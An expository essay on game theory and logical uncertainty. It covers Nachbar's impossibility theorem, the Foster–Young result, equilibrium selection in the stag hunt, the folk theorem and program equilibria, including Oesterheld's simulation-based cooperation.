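But suppose two people are playing matching pennies and each is certain that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed bias. The first player will show heads when the opponent's past moves make heads seem more likely than tails, and tails when they make it seem less likely. The second player does something similar. Both are wrong about each other, because each is responding to the other's past moves, which a coin wouldn't do. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, compares them to people who are each sure of being more sophisticated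 than the other.

This is an instance of a general theorem, which Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* and later strengthened. It concerns the strategies that each player considers possible for the other. Wyeth and colleagues summarise it as a conflict between four conditions:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies in the set, each learns to predict the other.
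- **Caution and symmetry.** If a strategy is in the set, so are trivial variants of it, such as one that shows tails whenever the original shows heads. The sets for the two players follow the same rules.
- **Purity.** For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains one that doesn't, and that only makes moves to which the original gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
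- **Consistency.** Each player has a strategy in the set that is a best response to its beliefs, or as close to one as anyone might ask.

In a large class of repeated games, no set can meet all four conditions. If the players care little enough about future rounds, this class includes every game in which neither player has a *weakly dominant* action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. For some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the result holds however much the players care about future rounds. In these games, the payoff a player can guarantee by committing to a single action is lower than the payoff the opponent can hold them to by randomising. In matching pennies, these payoffs are 0 and 1/2.

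The proof uses what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. In matching pennies, any strategy for the first player that doesn't randomise has an evil twin, which is a strategy for the second player that computes the first strategy's next move and shows the opposite. The twin needs only a copy of the first strategy and the record of past moves, so the two programs don't have to simulate each other. In the 1996 version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar describes making such variants by adding "a few lines of code".

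Caution and symmetry require the first player to consider the twin possible. Learnability implies that if the first player met the twin, it would come to predict the twin's moves. It would then expect to lose every round if it continued with its strategy. A player making best responses always expects at least 1/2 per round on average, so the strategy wasn't a best response.

Randomising doesn't help, because if a randomising strategy is a best response, the player must be indifferent between the moves it mixes, and a strategy that always picks one of those moves is also a best response. By purity, the set contains such a strategy, but the evil twin argument has already shown that it can't be a best response. So no strategy in the set is a best response, and consistency fails.

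Suppose two players both gain if they choose different actions and both lose if they choose the same one. In this game, the worst opponent, or evil twin, for a program that doesn't randomise is a copy of itself, because the two will choose the same action in every round.

This theorem applies to programs. Suppose the first player in matching pennies has a prior that gives some probability to every program that always produces a move, and cares only about the current round. If a program could play this player's best responses, its evil twin, which always shows the opposite side, would also be a program and would have some prior probability, say 1/1,000. The player shows heads only when it thinks the twin is at least as likely to show heads as tails, and the twin then shows tails. The same is true with heads and tails swapped, so the player gives the twin's actual move a probability of at most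 1/2 in every round. After ten rounds, the product of these probabilities is at most 1/1,024. But the product can't be less than the twin's prior probability of 1/1,000, because the twin is certain to make those moves. So no program can play the player's best responses.

A prior wide enough to be fair to all programs can therefore exclude the best responses to itself. Narrower priors have the same problem. Nachbar shows that the conditions of caution, symmetry and purity hold for the set of strategies that depend only on the last few rounds, and for the set that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can carry out. In the games that the theorem covers, a player who has learnt to predict every strategy in one of these sets will need a strategy outside it to take full advantage of those predictions. If both players reason this way, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain they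 would not use.

This weakens claim (b) only a little, because the formula for the opponent's move is still correct for any prior, and a wide prior works well against an opponent who isn't learning. It weakens claim (c) more. Nachbar argues that if players are to make best responses and also learn to predict each other, their priors must already contain something like an assumption of equilibrium. The priors must leave out some strategies that are trivial variants of ones the players consider possible, though the players need not know exactly what the other will do. Choosing the prior would then require a theory of equilibrium, and the equilibrium that Kalai and Lehrer's players reach would come partly from what was assumed in their priors.

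The theorem may not apply to games with a weakly dominant action, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. An impatient player there will defect forever whatever it believes, and "always defect" is a simple program that almost any prior would include. Nachbar also points out that prediction needn't fail, or even be likely to fail, when the conditions conflict. The theorem shows only that caution doesn't guarantee success. The conditions also don't depend on payoffs, though a prudent player might have good reasons to dismiss strategies that would be foolish for the opponent.

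Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, questions Nachbar's requirement that players be able to learn any strategy in the set. Norman shows that being able to learn *optimal* play is enough for play to approach equilibrium. With this weaker requirement, consistent beliefs are possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This seems a fair objection, since a player has little need to prepare for an evil twin that no sensible opponent would use. In matching pennies, though, a sensible opponent would want to use the evil twin.

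### Matching pennies for unknown prizes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a broader conclusion by making the players slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, two people play matching pennies once a day for small treats. The winner gets an ice cream cone if both coins show heads, a milkshake if both show tails, and a coke or a bag of chips for the other two combinations. Each player knows how much they like each treat but not how much the other player does.

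In the general version, each payoff in an ordinary game changes by its own small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins. The players know how the draw works, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then repeat the resulting game forever and see all the moves.

Suppose first that the players care only about the current round, and that both predict well. If one player is certain to show heads, the other will expect this and also make a definite choice. But no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium in matching pennies, so at least one player would be making a mistake. At least one player must therefore be randomising.

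A rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. Suppose the first player gets 1.03 for matching on heads, 0.98 for matching on tails and nothing otherwise. This player is indifferent only if they forecast that the other will show heads with probability exactly 98/201, or about 0.488. The forecast can depend on the moves so far but not on either player's payoffs, because the player doesn't know the opponent's payoffs and the opponent can't respond to payoffs they don't know. Before round 11 there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, so the player has at most that many possible forecasts for that round. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they make the player indifferent at any of these forecasts is zero. So with probability 1 neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

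Foster and Young credit the core of this argument to James Jordan, who used it in 1993 for players who ignore the future. They extend it to players who plan ahead. They show that for every prior and every method of learning, with probability 1, at least one player's average squared forecasting error doesn't go to zero and play doesn't settle near a Nash equilibrium.

If each player in matching pennies assumes that the other will follow the frequencies of its past moves, and makes a best response, the overall frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. In each round, though, each player makes a definite choice that the other has failed to predict. Someone watching the ordinary version of the game would see about half heads and half tails, and might wrongly conclude that the players had learnt to play the equilibrium.

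This makes it less clear that a player can remove empirical uncertainty by observation. An observer can learn a coin's bias because watching the coin doesn't change it. In Foster and Young's game, each move a player makes also gives the opponent evidence, and the opponent may then change what it was going to do.

Foster and Young's result is compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem because the priors it considers almost never contain a grain of truth. But the result depends on payoffs that can be any real number in a range. A prior can give positive probability to every program, but there are too many real numbers for it to do the same for them. If the players and their payoffs must all come from programs, Foster and Young's argument no longer applies as it stands, and Wyeth and colleagues have constructed a large class of strategies to which neither Foster and Young's result nor Nachbar's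 applies.

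## The view that games need a principle beyond uncertainty about programs

Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's result concern players who fail to predict each other. But in some games, even requiring each player to have accurate beliefs about what the other's program will output doesn't settle what they will do, because several sets of beliefs would each be accurate if the players held them. A theory of logical uncertainty doesn't determine which set the players will hold. This is the strongest reason for rejecting claim (c), that players who handle their uncertainty well need no separate theory of equilibrium.

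### Stag and hare

The standard example is the *stag hunt*. Two hunters separately decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q expects 4q from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only when q is above 3/4. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4, but the slightest change in either player's credence makes that player prefer one option to the other. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium *payoff-dominant* because it is better for both players. They call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant*, which in a symmetric game like this one means that hare is the better choice for someone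 who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Hare then yields 3, while stag yields 2 on average.

Now suppose the hunters are two programs that reason alike. If each has a credence of 0.9 that the other will hunt stag, both hunt stag, as they predicted. If each has a credence of 0.1, both hunt hare, again as they predicted. With a credence of 0.7, both also hunt hare, even though each predicted that the other would probably hunt stag. Their credences will be lower next time, so they will hunt hare again.

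### Why more computing doesn't choose

In matching pennies, if both players can work out a definite prediction of how they will play, one of them will want to make it false. In the stag hunt, neither player wants to do this, and more computation only makes them more confident in whatever they expected at the start.

Suppose each program starts with a quick guess at the probability that the other will play stag, finds its best response, and then works out what the other would do after the same calculation. If the initial guess is 0.8, the best response is stag. This raises the program's credence that the other will play stag to 1, so stag remains the best response at every later step. With an initial guess of 0.7, the best response is hare at the first step and all later ones.

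Logical induction has the same trouble. Imagine that the two programs play a stag hunt every day and both take their credences from a market of the kind Garrabrant and colleagues describe. If the price of "the other hunts stag today" stays above 75 cents, both hunt stag and the price approaches $1. If it stays below 75 cents, both hunt hare and it approaches zero. A trader who found a price of 10 cents too pessimistic and bought shares would lose money, because at that price the pessimists are right. Neither history gives traders a way to exploit the market, so the criterion for a good reasoner allows both. (This assumes that neither program treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, which programs that reason alike might have some reason to do.)

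In models of learning, something other than belief often determines which equilibrium players reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses large populations whose members revise their actions over time. If one equilibrium is better than the rest by a strong enough standard, sufficiently risk-seeking learners end up there. If one has a clearly better worst case, sufficiently risk-averse learners end up in that one, which in a stag hunt would mean hunting hare. Learners who adjust by trial and error, with occasional mistakes, can also settle on the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) attributes this to what each player loses when the other deviates. An observer can use these results to predict what certain learners will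 do, but they don't give a player who has to choose now a reason to expect the other player to hunt stag.

The stag hunt is a fairly mild case, since both players prefer the same equilibrium and could probably reach it by talking. Better technology might also help, for instance by letting them prove what they are about to do. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay about advanced AI systems, separates such problems from bargaining problems, in which the parties prefer different outcomes. More capable parties would not obviously find bargaining easier, because the obstacle is another party who is just as capable.

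### One meeting as many rounds

Players need some basis for their expectations about each other. Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) argued that repetition provides this basis even when players meet only once, and that it worsens the problem of choosing an equilibrium. Demski developed the argument a year later in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory.

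The argument begins with the observation that, in most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times and learn from the results. The players may actually repeat the game or only imagine doing so. Game theorists call the imagined repetition *fictitious play*.

A program can reason about rounds that never take place. A chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the next few moves mentally, loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real move depends on how the imagined game went, and Demski calls the real game *logically later* than the imagined one. To predict an opponent, a program can likewise examine similar games that are small enough to work out, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These simpler games serve as earlier rounds, so a program could play *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating at first and then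 copying the opponent's previous move, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that happens only once.

In this picture, predicting someone means trying to be logically later than they are. Two players who predict each other can't both be logically later unless logical time runs in a loop, and Demski thinks the idea of Nash equilibrium implicitly relies on such a loop.

Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously, but a related idea can be stated exactly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) describes programs that make a fixed move with some small probability, and otherwise simulate the opponent and respond to its simulated move. If the opponent is the same kind of program, its simulated copy may also run a simulation, and so on for a random number of levels. Oesterheld proved in 2019 that games between these programs correspond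 to repeated games in which players react only to the last round.

Imagined rounds may not be able to do everything real ones can. In a real repeated game, a player who punishes a defection knows that the opponent will see the punishment. Punishment in imagined rounds has an effect only if the opponent imagines the same rounds. A commenter on the 2018 post, dranorter, raised this problem by asking when players would have any incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. Players with incompatible notions may not even agree on which repeated game they are in.

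### The folk theorem

Repeating a game greatly enlarges its set of equilibria. The *folk theorem* applies to players who repeat a game forever and care only about their average payoff. It states that a Nash equilibrium can produce any combination of average payoffs that is both *feasible*, meaning that some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it, and *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. The players follow a schedule that produces these payoffs and punish anyone who departs from it.

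In the stag hunt, a player can always guarantee 3 by hunting hare, so any feasible pair of average payoffs above 3 can be sustained. If both players alternate between hunting stag together and hunting hare, each averages 3.5. They might instead hunt stag together in nine rounds out of ten, while in the tenth the first player hunts stag alone and the second hunts hare. The first player then averages 3.6 and the second 3.9. The first player may resent this, but refusing would lead both to hunt hare forever, for an average of 3.

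*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, an online dialogue from 2023, gives a much nastier example. A hundred prisoners each control a dial that goes from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Everyone wants it as low as possible, yet everyone sets 99. Their rule is that if anyone goes below the expected setting, everyone must set 100 in the next round. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature from 99 to 98.31 for one round, then suffers a round at 100 instead of 99, so a gain of 0.69 degrees is followed by a loss of 1. Refusing to join in the punishment also breaks the rule and brings on another round of it, so no prisoner can gain by acting alone.

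Many readers objected that no sane group would behave this way. One pointed out that if two prisoners set their dials to 30, the temperature would be 98.6 even with everyone else at 100, so both would be better off than before. Another mentioned *strong* Nash equilibrium, a stricter concept that rules out arrangements in which a group could do better by changing its choices together. These are good objections to the story, but they barely weaken the argument against claim (c). There is an equilibrium at every temperature from 30 up to nearly 99.3, and a preference for those that withstand group deviations is the sort of further principle that the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

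Demski writes that repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two players will meet ten times, and each must choose in advance between tit-for-tat and defecting every time. With the payoffs used earlier, two tit-for-tat players get 20 each and two constant defectors get 10 each. If a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 12 and the other gets 9. Tit-for-tat is then the better choice for anyone who thinks the other player will choose it with probability above 1/9. This threshold is much more encouraging than 3/4, but two players who are both below it will defect, as each expected of the other.

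Demski objects that if players repeat the whole repeated game to learn which of its equilibria is best, they are still playing a repeated game. Their moves still serve two purposes, learning what the opponent does and teaching the opponent what to expect, and nobody has a good account of how to pursue both at once.

Players who can read each other's code can still face many equilibria. Fortnow (2008) describes a folk theorem that Tennenholtz proved in 2004 for two players who each submit a program with access to both programs' text. Any individually rational play can be an equilibrium, even if the game is played only once. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium when neither player knows anything about the other's program, but many more when the programs can read each other.

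### Choosing before any experience

The players could also try to avoid the problem by settling on a policy before they learn anything, as updateless decision theory recommends. An agent following this theory picks the policy that does best according to its prior. This lets a single agent coordinate with itself across different situations, because it has the same prior in all of them.

Two agents have no such guarantee. Demski compares them to people in moral philosophy who choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which position in it they will have. If each person steps behind their own veil, they can't check that the veils match. People often have similar priors in practice, which Demski attributes to their having lived in the same world for a long time and learned a lot about it. If they set aside what they have learned, they lose that reason to expect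 their priors to agree. Two players who measure the simplicity of programs in different languages also lack a reason to expect agreement. Each agent also wants the other to respond to its policy rather than the reverse, so each has an incentive to commit first, when it knows least.

Demski concludes that players have to learn their way into an equilibrium, even if they learn only the results of calculations. Demski even interprets programs that search for proofs of each other's cooperation as, in effect, players of a repeated game. Demski admits that this argument is far from a proof. The folk theorem is solid, and so is the point that nothing forces separate agents to share a prior. But the claim that every route to equilibrium involves some kind of repetition is a generalisation from the models people have built so far.

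### No best player

In a reply to the 2019 post, the forum user cousin_it wrote that there is no best player of multiplayer games. Which player does best depends on which others exist, and so does the best way of choosing a player. On this view, updateless decision theory solves part of the problem, and it is sensible to look for a way to solve more of it. Another commenter supported the first point by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on which players one meets.

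*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* identifies some of the games that updateless decision theory does handle. If all the players have the same payoffs, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to use the theory, and this gives everyone the highest possible expected payoff. The post concludes that an agent can therefore use the theory without assuming that the others do. That goes a little too far, because an equilibrium strategy is only sure to be a best response if the others play their equilibrium strategies too. Suppose two people each say red or blue, and win a prize if they say the same colour. "Both say red" and "both say blue" are equally good policies, and the theory has no way to choose between them. The equilibrium result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma or the stag hunt, because the players' payoffs in those games can differ.

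Demski accepted that no strategy is best against everyone, but thought this was the wrong comparison. A single agent has no strategy that is best in every environment either, but it does have one that is best given its uncertainty about the environment, and this makes for a fairly satisfying theory. Demski would like a similar theory for games, with no reasoning that applies only to other agents. That is very close to claim (c), so Demski is better described as someone who wants the claim to be true but can't find a theory that makes it true.

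One reply was that game theory doesn't need players to reason in any particular way. It applies to the three mating types of the side-blotched lizard, which presumably don't reason about equilibrium, and it sets limits on what any player can achieve alone. This is a reasonable defence of using equilibrium to describe players, but it doesn't help the hunter, who already knows that there are two equilibria, decide what to do.

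### One instruction and three solution concepts

Part of claim (c) still holds, and a result in logic shows which part. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, by Halpern and Moses, gives every player of a game the same instruction. Roughly, a player who believes that they are about to use a certain strategy, and that no other strategy would give them a higher expected payoff, should use it. The paper then varies what the players believe before the game.

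| Players' beliefs | Play that fits the instruction |
|---|---|
| One shared prior, in which the players' strategies are independent | Nash equilibrium |
| One shared prior, in which they may be correlated | Correlated equilibrium |
| Priors that may differ | Rationalizable strategies |

A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies. One can picture a mediator who draws a combination from it and privately tells each player their own part, and the distribution is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying. Halpern and Moses use this game, in which Alice picks the row and Bob the column:

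| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players toss fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium and expect 2 each. Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than bottom right, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own move. If Alice hears "top", Bob is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right". Assuming he obeys, top and bottom both give her an expected payoff of 2, so she gains nothing by disobeying. If she hears "bottom", Bob must have heard "left", and obeying gets her 4 instead of 3. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and when both obey, each expects 8/3.

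A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some beliefs about the other players' strategies, where those strategies are themselves best responses to some beliefs, and so on. This is a weak requirement. In the stag hunt, it allows Ann to hunt stag because she expects Bob to hunt stag, while Bob hunts hare because he expects Ann to hunt hare.

So the three concepts share one rule of rationality and differ in what the players believe, much as a supporter of claim (c) would hope. But the instruction doesn't supply those beliefs. Even in the first row of the table, the most demanding, the players follow the instruction perfectly whether they both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Halpern and Moses also note that players can't simply run the instruction like an ordinary program, because whether a player believes something depends on the strategies that everyone is using. In a given setting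 there may be one way to carry it out, several, or none.

### Putting the choice into the prior

A supporter of claim (c) can reply that which equilibrium people reach is a fact about which programs exist. If 80% of the programs in circulation hunt stag, a player who knows this should hunt stag, and if only 60% do, the player should hunt hare. A visitor to Britain drives on the left because other drivers there do, and doesn't need a theory of why they do. On this view, the choice between equilibria becomes part of the player's prior over programs, which evidence can improve like any other belief.

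This is a good answer for someone joining an existing population, and it keeps claim (b) intact, but it places heavy demands on the prior. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability* (Weinstein and Yildiz 2007) shows that tiny differences in what players believe about each other's beliefs can decide between equilibria. In one of its examples, adapted from a 1989 paper by Rubinstein, two players can each join an attack or stay out. Staying out is worth 0. Joining is worth θ if the other player joins and θ − 1 if not. When θ is 2/5, this is a kind of stag hunt, in which joining is best for a player whose credence that the other will join is above 3/5.

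Suppose θ is equally likely to be 2/5 or −2/5, and only the first player sees which. If θ is 2/5, the first player's computer sends the other a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, but each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. If twenty messages get through, both players know that θ is 2/5, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels.

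They should still stay out. A second player who has received nothing assigns probability 2/3 to θ being −2/5, in which case the first player certainly won't join, so the second player stays out. A first player who sent one message and got no confirmation assigns probability 2/3 to the message having been lost, and therefore to the second player staying out, so the first player stays out too. The same reasoning applies after each further message, including the twentieth. If the −2/5 is changed to 6/5, a value at which joining is best whatever the other does, the same kind of reasoning leads to joining, and players who have exchanged twenty messages should join.

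The players in the two versions agree that θ is 2/5 and have the same beliefs about each other's beliefs up to a very high level. Their beliefs differ only above that level, yet they end up in opposite equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz prove more generally that if every action would be the best one under some possible payoffs, a slight change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. Their *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the result to repeated games, where suitable small changes can single out any payoff the folk theorem allows. A detailed enough prior therefore determines an equilibrium, but which one may depend on beliefs so many levels up that the players have never formed them clearly.

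One weakness of the example is that the payoffs that start the chain had a prior probability of one half. If the players share a prior that makes such payoffs rare, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives in two-player, two-action games, and the other equilibrium can't spread in this way. But *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors* (Oyama and Tercieux, 2005) shows that once priors may differ, no equilibrium in almost any game is safe from small changes unless it is the only rationalizable outcome. A defender of claim (c) who could assume a common prior would therefore have a principled reason to expect hare, which might be disappointing. But Demski finds no basis for that assumption among agents who haven't yet learned from a shared world.

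Watching the population may not settle the question either, because several models of another agent can fit the same evidence, a difficulty Clifton discusses in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. When everyone hunts hare, a program that always hunts hare behaves exactly like one that would switch to stag as soon as it expected others to do so. A player wondering whether the group could move to the better equilibrium needs to know which kind of program is common, and can't learn this by watching everyone hunt hare for longer.

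The answer is weakest for people who are writing the programs. Suppose a manual advises every programmer to work out which programs exist and make a best response. If its readers write most of the programs, then which programs exist depends on which ones they expect to exist. A prior that favours stag and a prior that favours hare would each be accurate if they all adopted it. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) considers AI developers in roughly this situation, each deploying a system to act on its behalf, and treats the choice of a prior as a coordination problem alongside the choice of an equilibrium. Clifton suggests that the developers coordinate on both before deployment. Their beliefs about each other's programs would then be accurate because of an agreement that neither could have calculated from the code.

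## Whether two programs can each work out the other's move

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs a move, so there is no uncertainty about which programs are playing. This is the case most favourable to the reduction thesis. By claim (a), any uncertainty that remains is logical, so the programs might be able to remove it by calculation.

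A program can try to work out its opponent's move by running the opponent's program, and then choose the best response. Given enough time, this works if the opponent's move doesn't depend on what its own opponent does, as when it plays digits of pi. It fails when both programs use this method, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever outputs a move. A faster computer doesn't help, because there is no output to find, whereas a remote digit of pi has a definite value before anyone calculates it.

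### A program that does the opposite

No method of prediction, however clever, can avoid the loop against every opponent. The proof uses *diagonalisation*, which means constructing a program that consults a prediction of its own output and does the opposite.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect first player for matching pennies, the player who wins when the coins match. This program, P, has no source of randomness. It reads the opponent's code, always shows heads or tails in the end, and always shows the same side as the opponent. It can use any method at all. Now write a program D for the second player:

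1. D reads the code of the program it is playing.
2. D runs that program, giving it D's own code to read.
3. If the program shows heads, D shows tails. If it shows tails, D shows heads.

(D needs its own text for the second step. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, but it can carry a template and fill in the template with the template's own text, a trick that programmers call *quining*.)

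When P plays D, D first runs P on the same input, sees which side P will show, and shows the opposite. The coins therefore always differ, but a perfect first player would have matched them, so no program can be a perfect first player. Nachbar's evil twin applies the same idea to a repeated game, using a copy of a strategy for that game instead of a program that reads code.

The argument depends on P always showing a side eventually. Without that requirement, plain simulation would match every opponent that ever moves, and against D both programs would run forever. A game therefore needs a rule for programs that never finish. Suppose that in a stag hunt such a program counts as hunting hare. Then a program that simulates its opponent and copies its move makes a best response to every possible opponent, including those that run forever. Two of these programs playing each other never finish,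 so both hunt hare. If never finishing counted as hunting stag instead, both would hunt stag. In matching pennies, no such rule works for both players, because any pair of default moves makes one of them lose. Whatever program that player uses, some opponent can simulate it and make the winning reply.

### What economists concluded

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to define a perfectly rational player. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) complained that it was easy to name ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one. In the second part of the paper (1988), he explored what it would take to treat rational players as computing machines. The machines could begin by exchanging their *Gödel numbers*, whole numbers that encode their complete programs.

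Binmore wanted a rational player to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit their mistakes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes him comparing a player who can't do this to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. But a machine that tries to cope with all opponents by simulating their reasoning gets into the loop. Cubitt and Sugden (2014) report in *Common reasoning in games* that Binmore took this regress to show that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal".

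Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved a similar result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer: no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Anderlini found that this also holds when one considers only machines that optimise economically, so the result does not depend on silly opponents that nobody would submit. Even a contrarian like D can be a sensible opponent, since in matching pennies it does just what the second player would like to do. Anderlini traced the difficulty to the fact that it is impossible to always decide whether a player is rational.

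Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, was more hopeful. Canning's players use algorithms that are common knowledge, and they can act rationally if they face only opponents with rational algorithms and play only games from a natural class of solvable games. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm. Programmers therefore have to decide which opponents their program will be rational against before they write it, and two programmers could decide differently.

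None of this refutes claim (a), because D's move against P follows from the two programs, and a third program can find it by running them. Someone who hasn't worked out a digit of pi could eventually do so by thinking more, but P can't predict D correctly this way, because D's move depends on what P concludes. So describing logical uncertainty as "removable by thinking alone" claims too much when the thinker is also a player.

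The argument also allows for a program that correctly deduces the outputs of many others, as *Decision Theories*, an online series about a tournament for programs, points out. It will always fail against some opponent. When that happens, a well-written program reports that it doesn't know, instead of running forever or giving a wrong answer, but it still has to make a move.

### Comparing source code

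A program can avoid the loop by not predicting the opponent at all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can compare the opponent's text with its own, cooperate if they are identical and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the original program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz (2004) calls a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. McAfee and Howard had described the same program in the 1980s. Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games relies on this kind of comparison.

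Cooperating only with identical programs is extremely fragile. In Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, gives the example of one programmer writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule but defect against each other because their source code differs. An extra space would have the same effect. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer can add a list of acceptable variants, but then the programmer has already worked out which programs will cooperate, and the program only checks the list.

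Looser comparisons of text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway. Filan, who took part in a later tournament with short programs and a time limit, thought such simple checks were still better than nothing for a program that couldn't do a real analysis.

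### Simulation that stops at random

Oesterheld's solution is to stop the simulation at random, which makes a single game work like a repeated one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the program plays a copy of itself. The first run has a 0.1 chance of stopping at once. If it doesn't, it starts a simulated run of the other copy, which also has a 0.1 chance of stopping at once, and so on. The chance that the chain has exactly n runs is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1, and the average number of runs is 1/0.1 = 10. The chain ends with probability 1 and has about a 1% chance of going beyond 44 runs.

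The last run in the chain cooperates, because the program cooperates when it stops. The run that started it copies this move, and so does each earlier run, back to the real program. So the two copies always cooperate, however long the chain is.

A program that always defects does worse against this one. It finds a cooperator one time in ten, when it gets 3, and otherwise gets 1:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

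If it had cooperated, it would have got 2. More generally, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. It can't behave differently in a simulation, because it receives the same code to read there. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 2 if the other cooperates and a further 1 for defecting, so the opponent expects

2(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

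The opponent's expected payoff increases with p as long as ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. A smaller ε makes defection even less attractive but lengthens the calculation. At ε = 0.01, a constant defector earns 1.02, while two copies need an average of 100 runs each.

The copying program doesn't compare texts, so extra spaces make no difference to it. It can also run the opponent's code without understanding it. That could be a considerable advantage if the opponent is a large neural network, because proving anything about such a network may be difficult or impossible.

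Random stopping also gets round the diagonal argument, though not by predicting better. Let the program play matching pennies, with heads in place of cooperation, against a contrarian that simulates it and shows the opposite side. If a is the probability that the copying program shows heads, the contrarian shows heads with probability 1 − a, so

a = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − a),

which gives a = 10/19, or about 0.53. The coins match 49.9% of the time, close to the one half that the first player gets in equilibrium. The simulation gives the first player a sample of the contrarian's behaviour, and the real move may well be different. (Reflective oracles, idealised devices for mutual prediction, also randomise where a definite answer would be contradictory.)

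### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

With more than two players, the number of runs Oesterheld's program starts can grow without end. If each run simulates two opponents with probability 0.9, it starts 1.8 new runs on average, and each of those starts another 1.8. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, sometimes helps, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a game in which it doesn't. In that game, the second and third players can each help everyone or only themselves, and the first player can transfer some payoff from one of them to the other. If the first player simulates only the second and sees a defection, it can't tell whom to penalise, because the second may just have been punishing the third.

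Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a program that uses a sequence of random numbers to decide how many imagined rounds come before its own. It then simulates all the players in those earlier rounds, giving them later parts of the same sequence. Each simulated player has fewer rounds before its own, so the simulations have to stop when they reach the first round. The program can use a whole history of imagined moves rather than a single move.

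If the programs share the same random sequence, they can sustain any feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs, which is nearly everything that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing texts. If each program has only its own random numbers, they can sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but no simulation-based program can achieve the full range. The paper leaves open exactly which outcomes are possible without shared randomness. It does prove a folk theorem for this case in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, since the other player's cooperation adds 2 and one's own defection adds 1.

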